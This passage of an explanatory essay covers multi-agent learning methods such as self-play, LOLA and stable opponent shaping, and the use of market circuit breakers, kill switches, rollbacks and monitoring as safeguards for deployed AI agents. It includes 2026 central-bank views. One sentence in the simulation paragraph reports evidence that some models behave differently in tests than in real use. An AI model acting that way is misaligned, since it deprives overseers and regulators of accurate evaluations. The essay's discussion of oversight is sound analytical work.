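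Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads, and c is 0.2. In the first round, Even settles at 89.6% heads and Odd at 26.3%. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39% in the second round, 48% and 50% in the third, and values within half a percentage point of 50% for both players in the fourth.

Stratego is a much harder test because each player hides the types of their 40 pieces and the game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which placed it third on the site's all-time list. It also won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. But the neural network version only approximates the three steps, and it needed extra processing to remove occasional blunders.

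Other developers had steadied self-play by training agents against past versions of themselves. Lowe and colleagues similarly gave each agent two or three policies and picked one at random for every episode, so that its competitors could not specialise against a single policy. These agents beat agents with only one policy.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which replaced DeepNash as the state of the art in Stratego and beat the game's most decorated human player by a large margin. Ataraxos combines self-play with search during the game, and its training took orders of magnitude less computing and data than earlier efforts.

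In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a simpler method for a two-player strategy game with hidden information: plain policy-gradient self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It consistently played better with a running average of its network's parameters than with the latest ones. This resembles the averaging that helped in the xy game, though averaging a network's parameters is not the same as averaging its policies.

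These victories show that self-play can produce very strong players in two-player zero-sum games, even without elaborate methods to stabilise training, but not that the learners reached an equilibrium. In each case, one team also controlled both sides of every training game.

### Learning that anticipates other learners

Extragradient forecasts where another agent will go but doesn't consider how to influence it. That matters when a partner responds to the learner's own choices, like the shop that copied its rival's price. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes this influence into account. An ordinary learner changes its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner raises

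V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the other agent's predicted next learning step. This step depends on θ₁, so the learner can choose θ₁ partly to steer it.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, with an average reward of −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and 81% of them learned *tit-for-tat*, compared with 21% of ordinary learners. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In repeated matching pennies, 98.8% of LOLA learners reached the equilibrium, while none of the ordinary learners did.

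LOLA can also benefit an agent whose partner does not use it. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners. But these versions of LOLA had access to the partner's exact parameters and reward function. In a harder game, players could collect coins of either colour, but taking a coin of the other player's colour hurt that player. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that players would reach by collecting coins indiscriminately.

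LOLA can fail when both agents use it. Letcher and colleagues show this with two riders on a tandem who face opposite directions and push with forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so each would like to pedal forwards, but both suffer if the forces don't roughly cancel. Any pair with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium with an average loss of 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, LOLA riders settle at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. In what Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour, each rider pushes harder because it predicts that the other will ease off in response, but neither does.

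Their correction, *stable opponent shaping*, splits the LOLA update into a part that responds to the other agent's predicted step and a part meant to influence that step. In the xy game, the first part is the same as extragradient. The algorithm reduces the second part whenever it would oppose the first too strongly, and reduces it almost to nothing near a point where all the gradients are zero. With this change, the riders reached an average loss of 0, and the method learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. Letcher and colleagues prove that it converges in any game with smooth losses, provided the agents start close enough to a suitable stable point and learn slowly enough.

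Later methods changed how a learner predicts its opponent's behavior. A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners play each other. *COLA* (2022) tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and *LOQA* (2024) models the opponent as a Q-learner. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

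A newer approach lets agents read one another's policies. A neural network's parameters are hard for another agent to interpret, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents each policy as ordinary computer code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and then revises it using error messages and the scores from test games. The agents take turns, so the opponent's code stays fixed during each revision.

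In three small coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome, even in one where each player could lose 30 points for a mismatch. In a grid world where two agents had to collect food together, performance varied widely and fell in later rounds. The algorithm records every round and returns the best pair of programs, in this case from the 16th round, so it can still give a useful result if it never converges. But it requires agents to disclose their code, which Lin and colleagues justify for teams with a common goal and for zero-sum self-play, where a single developer can run both sides.

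### Agents with different owners

Most guarantees for these methods assume that one designer sets every agent's learning rule, or that the agents' interests are identical or exactly opposed. Ash and Birch meet neither condition, since they have separate owners and only partly opposed interests. They also don't know each other's parameters, rewards or learning rates. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, found that many studies rely on unrealistic assumptions or do not generalise to other settings.

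A company can still use some of these methods by itself, such as monitoring its rewards for sudden changes, clipping its policy updates or learning more slowly while it is winning. But like the ten trading firms, it has little reason to slow its own learning for the sake of stability. It has more reason to use LOLA, which can raise its own reward, but a rival is unlikely to share the information LOLA works best with. If both companies adopted LOLA, they might also end up like the riders on the tandem.

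Good training also does not protect a group from later changes outside it. Ash could train all its vans' programs together with a shared critic and then freeze their policies, which would stop the learning loop within its own fleet. If Birch then installed a new program, Ash's policies would face traffic that had not occurred in training. Ash would have to retrain, putting the two companies in a replacement loop that neither one's training method controls.

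## Trading halts and other safeguards for deployed agents

An outside party may be able to limit the damage that agents do together, even when the agents have different owners. Stock exchanges have tried this for decades with *circuit breakers*, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move past a set limit. Circuit breakers are the best-tested safeguard of this kind, though almost all the experience with them comes from markets.

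### How exchanges stop trading

A five-second trading pause ended the fall in E-minis on 6 May 2010. The CME's software stopped trading when it found that the stop-loss orders waiting in its system would, if triggered, push the price outside a set range.

Circuit breakers for the whole US market work more slowly. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, official guidance for investors, sets out thresholds at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading in shares, options and futures for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m., according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. A 20% fall closes the markets for the day.

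Regulators approved these thresholds in 2012. Under the rule in force in 2010, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a fall of that size would not halt trading after 2:30 p.m. The large sale of E-minis began at 2:32, after that cutoff, and the Dow's loss peaked at a little over 9%, below the threshold, so the rule did not halt trading.

Individual shares have *price bands*, which prevent trades outside a set range. The exchanges filed the plan for these in April 2011 to replace a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, according to an SEC order published on GovInfo. The trial rule stopped trading only after a price had already jumped. The middle of the range is the average price over the previous five minutes, according to a 2024 notice in the Federal Register. The undated *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, an exchange operator, lists bands of 5% either way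 for the most heavily traded shares above $3, 10% for other shares above $3, and 20% for shares between $0.75 and $3. A 5% band around $39.98 would have blocked the one-cent trades in Accenture shares, because it would have prevented any trade below about $37.98.

If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers take all those offers, or sellers cancel them, within that time. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend, according to the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan's website. The countdown helps distinguish a brief gap in the order book from a real shortage of buyers.

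Because the bands move with the price, they pause trading only when a fall is fast. A share that loses 1% every minute is always about 2.5% below its average for the previous five minutes, so it stays inside a 5% band. After twenty minutes it has lost 18% without a trading pause. The market-wide breaker would stop a slow fall like this within a day, but it measures each day's fall from the previous day's close.

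### Four tests

The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash is the best-known success of circuit breakers, although it applied only to futures and may not have been the only reason the crash ended.

Price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Most were in *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning, many shares were paused or had not yet opened, so arbitrageurs could not value the baskets or trade them.

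SPY and IVV both track the S&P 500, but at their lowest points SPY was down about 8% and IVV about 26%. The index was down only about 5%, partly because its calculation used Friday's closing price for every share that had not opened. It therefore never reached the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt. Each pause was a reasonable response to one share's price, but together the pauses disrupted the trading that keeps related prices consistent. The exchanges later changed their procedures for reopening shares after a pause.

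China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index of large shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the index reached the first threshold soon after one o'clock, and the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday, it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening and reached 7% within a minute or two after the pause. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

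The US market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. All four halts came at the 7% threshold:

| Date | Time of halt | Fall in the S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| **9 March** | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| **12 March** | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| **16 March** | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| **18 March** | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. An industry group that reviewed the halts concluded that they had calmed the market and recommended keeping the thresholds. But the group included the exchanges that run the breaker, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts didn't fail, since the pandemic gave investors good reason to sell, but for the same reason March 2020 is weak evidence on whether a long halt can stop a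 self-reinforcing fall.

### Selling before the door closes

The Chinese regulator said that its circuit breaker had produced a *magnet effect* but had not caused the fall. In a magnet effect, traders hurry to sell because they expect a halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described the mechanism in 1994.

Suppose a fund can sell now at a cost of 0.5%, because buyers are scarce, or wait until the afternoon and sell at no extra cost. If a circuit breaker closes the market for the day before then, the fund expects to lose 3%. When the probability of a closure is p, waiting costs 3p per cent on average, so the fund should sell now if p is above one sixth. Its sale moves the price closer to the limit that triggers the breaker, which raises p for everyone else. The breaker therefore creates a reaction loop whose gain rises as the price approaches the limit.

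The fund's best choice depends heavily on the length of the halt. If a 15-minute pause would cost it only 0.3%, it does better to wait even if the pause is certain. This may explain much of the difference between China and the US. After China's short pause, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market for the day, whereas in the US the gap between the first halt and a closure is 13 points.

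The evidence is mixed and hard to interpret, because a price that reaches a limit has usually been moving fast already. Prices will therefore appear to accelerate towards limits even if the limits have no effect. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on Taiwan's stock exchange sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. In Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect. The fund's calculation would predict this difference, since a Spanish trader who waits loses only a few minutes.

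In China, investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares kept falling after the breaker was removed, and the main Shanghai index ended January more than a fifth lower. The breaker therefore can't explain the whole fall, but it probably helps explain why prices fell so quickly from one threshold to the next.

### Adapting safeguards to agents that learn

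Hammond and colleagues suggest several safeguards for groups of AI agents, including forced pauses like those on exchanges. A pause interrupts the reaction loop and gives people time to investigate, but it doesn't change the agents' rules. If the two booksellers' programs had paused for a week when the fly book reached a million dollars, they would have gone on multiplying each other's prices afterwards. But in the 2010 flash crash, the pause let new buyers in, which lowered the loop gain before the trading programs resumed.

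Learning agents may also adapt to trading halts. A trading program that loses money whenever a halt traps it could learn from those losses to sell earlier the next time, contributing to the magnet effect. A circuit breaker that worked well at first might therefore become less effective as the programs adapt.

Returning agents to earlier policies acts on the learning loop and can undo a change that correcting the agents' settings would not. In the stag hunt, lowering the exploration rate left both hunters stuck on hare, but also restoring both of their old policies would put them back on stag. Restoring only one would make things worse. A hunter who went back to choosing stag 85% of the time, while the other still chose it 2% of the time, would earn about 0.28 on average, compared with 1.48 before the rollback. An old policy is suited to how the agent's partners behaved when it was learned,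 so all the owners need to roll back together. For agents built on language models, the rollback also has to cover their notes, since restoring the model alone would leave what they have learned in place. A rollback cannot cancel trades or journeys that have already happened.

Staggered updates slow the replacement loop and prevent thousands of agents from changing on the same day. They do not need to be very gradual to work. In the road model, imbalances shrank when a tenth of the drivers updated each day, and they would shrink even faster if half did. A single developer could stagger updates to its own model, but several developers would have to coordinate their schedules.

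Security is the main argument against staggering updates. Breeden warns that if a developer releases a fix and users are slow to install it, attackers can study the fix to discover the weakness it repairs. But rapid updates are risky too, and she cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted firms in 2024. A sensible rule would probably treat security fixes and changes in behaviour differently, but it may be hard to fix a security weakness in a language model without also changing its behaviour.

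Limiting how much and how often agents update is the most direct way to stabilize the feedback loop among them. The learner whose partner suddenly switched from going left 80% of the time to 30% lost 1.8 in reward before it adapted. If a rule had limited the partner to a change of one percentage point per round, the learner would have had an estimate at most about nine points out of date and would have lost 0.45.

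The same rule would make the partner take 50 rounds to respond to a real change, such as a closed bridge. Small steps also don't guarantee stability, as the outward drift in matching pennies showed. Enforcement is even harder, because a regulator can see a firm's trades but not its training runs, and an agent that learns by taking notes might comply with a limit on training while changing its behaviour every hour.

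Others propose using a wider range of underlying models. This mainly weakens the reaction loop, because agents are less likely to all respond in the same way, and it limits how many agents a single faulty model can affect. In Kohli's simulation of wealth managers, however, having ten equal providers made no measurable difference to worst-case selling, because the agents shared risk rules as well as models. Customers may also undo the diversity through the replacement loop, by moving to whichever model performs best. A rule against switching would leave some of them with a worse product.

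Monitoring the whole system can help people decide when to use the other safeguards, though it does not interrupt any loop by itself. Breeden suggests that central banks could use AI agents for this, perhaps with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system. False alarms are a serious problem because runaways are rare. Suppose one happens on one day in a thousand, and an alarm detects 99% of them but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Over a thousand days it will go off about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false alarms. Stopping the market each time would do a lot of needless harm, but if the authority learned to ignore the alarm, it would miss the real emergency.

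Simulation before release can expose both reaction loops and learning loops, provided it includes the right agents. The Bank of England has run stress exercises in several rounds so that participants can respond to what others did. But a developer usually lacks its rivals' agents and must guess how they will behave. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Even an accurate simulation describes the agents only as they were at release.

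### Rules in force

Binding rules already cover automated trading programs, whether or not they use AI. Since 2018, EU law has required trading venues to be able to halt trading after a large price movement. It also requires firms to test their trading programs, set limits on their orders and have a *kill function* that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. In the US, a 2010 rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that are clearly wrong or exceed set financial limits.

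The case of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why it is worth having a way to stop one firm's program. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A kill switch therefore also depends on staff recognising when to use it.

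These rules apply to one firm or one venue at a time. A program that passes its tests may still get caught in a runaway feedback loop with other programs, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. The EU rules also require new tests when a firm makes a substantial update, which suits a program that people rewrite twice a year better than one that changes slightly every night. The EU's AI Act does not solve these problems, since its list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but not trading. Breeden acknowledges that existing financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

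British regulators also have powers over critical third parties, which are outside companies that the financial system depends on. These powers could cover the AI and cloud providers that many firms share. In April 2026, however, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal. A minister said the government expected to choose the first companies to be covered during the year.

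### Proposals from central banks

Officials discussing AI agents in 2026 have mostly raised questions for study. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She said simulations could explore this, along with whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough.

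She also raised the possibility of building public aims into agents' objectives, which would act on the learning loop by changing what the agents learn to do. Even modest concern for others could change an agent's decision. Suppose, as with the ten trading firms, that selling at once earns an agent's client a net 2 units and costs each of the other nine firms 1. The other firms' losses total 9 units, so the agent would hold back if it gave them more than about 22% of the weight it gives its client's gain.

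Getting agents to apply that weight is the hard part. An agent would need to estimate how much harm its sale does, which depends on what the other agents are about to do. Its owner would profit from setting the weight as low as possible. Breeden herself warns that agents' objectives may drift away from public aims, so an agent that starts with the right weight may not keep it.

In an article of 30 September 2026, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for "rigorous model testing" before and after deployment to make sure that people can intervene effectively. The title of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, puts this more dramatically. According to Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, he thinks formal regulation may follow but is not the right place to start. His main concern was advanced models that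 improve themselves, which he compared to a closed loop. Many agents adapting to one another is a different problem, which testing one model at a time would not detect.

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that autonomous agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. The committee judged that important financial functions still made limited use of such agents. According to Business Quarter, it called for safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority, but did not set out a circuit breaker designed for them.

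In a survey of financial firms that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. 22% reported agents with "conditional autonomy", but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. The categories overlap. Because the percentages are shares of firms rather than of money, even a small one could include some very large traders.

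In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, consulted on 12 proposed practices for responsible use of AI, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The Board cannot make binding rules, so the practices will become obligations only where national authorities adopt them.

### What a pause needs

Circuit breakers suit exchanges unusually well because all trades pass through one system that can stop them, prices can signal that something is wrong, and everyone can safely wait for at least a few minutes once trading stops. Outside an exchange, one or more of these conditions is often missing.

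For online shops, the conditions are fairly easy to meet. The platform that lists the fly book could compare each new price with the book's past prices and hold any increase of more than tenfold until a person approved it, keeping the old price up in the meantime. But if the sellers used separate websites, each site would have to apply the check itself.

Routing programs are harder to halt. A city can close a bridge, but it can't pause the programs of Ash and Birch, and vans that stop in the road would block traffic. A safe state for vans would be a fixed plan, such as sending Ash over the bridge and Birch round the ring road until the traffic settles. The companies would have to agree on that plan beforehand, because in an emergency each would want the bridge. In general, a safe state is anything the agents can do for a while without responding to one another, even if they keep moving.

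A safeguard can cause trouble even when its trigger signal is clear. The German solar installations were all set to shut off at the same grid frequency, so the safeguard could have caused the blackout it was meant to prevent. Breakers for AI agents would carry the same risk if every agent switched to its safe state at the same threshold.

Bank deposits are a more pressing example, given the Financial Policy Committee's concern about agents that move savings quickly. Banks could pause withdrawals by agents, and some have already restricted outside services' automated access to customers' accounts. But freezing accounts is not a safe state for long, because people and companies need their money to pay rent and wages. A long freeze would harm them far more than a 15-minute halt harms a trader. As with the fund, agents that expected a freeze would have a strong reason to withdraw early, and could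 start a run. Deposit insurance weakens that reason because customers expect to get their money back, so a freeze would be safer for insured savings than for large company accounts above the insurance limit.

Agents that work across many websites and services have no central exchange that could halt them. The nearest equivalent is the company that supplies their model, which could suspend access for all of them. To know when to do this, it would need data on activity across thousands of other companies' systems, most of which it can't see. A sudden suspension could also interrupt payments and orders partway through, and every customer would lose service at once. The company could reduce that damage by refusing new tasks and letting agents finish those already under way, but in a fast runaway feedback loop, the unfinished tasks might be the ones causing harm.
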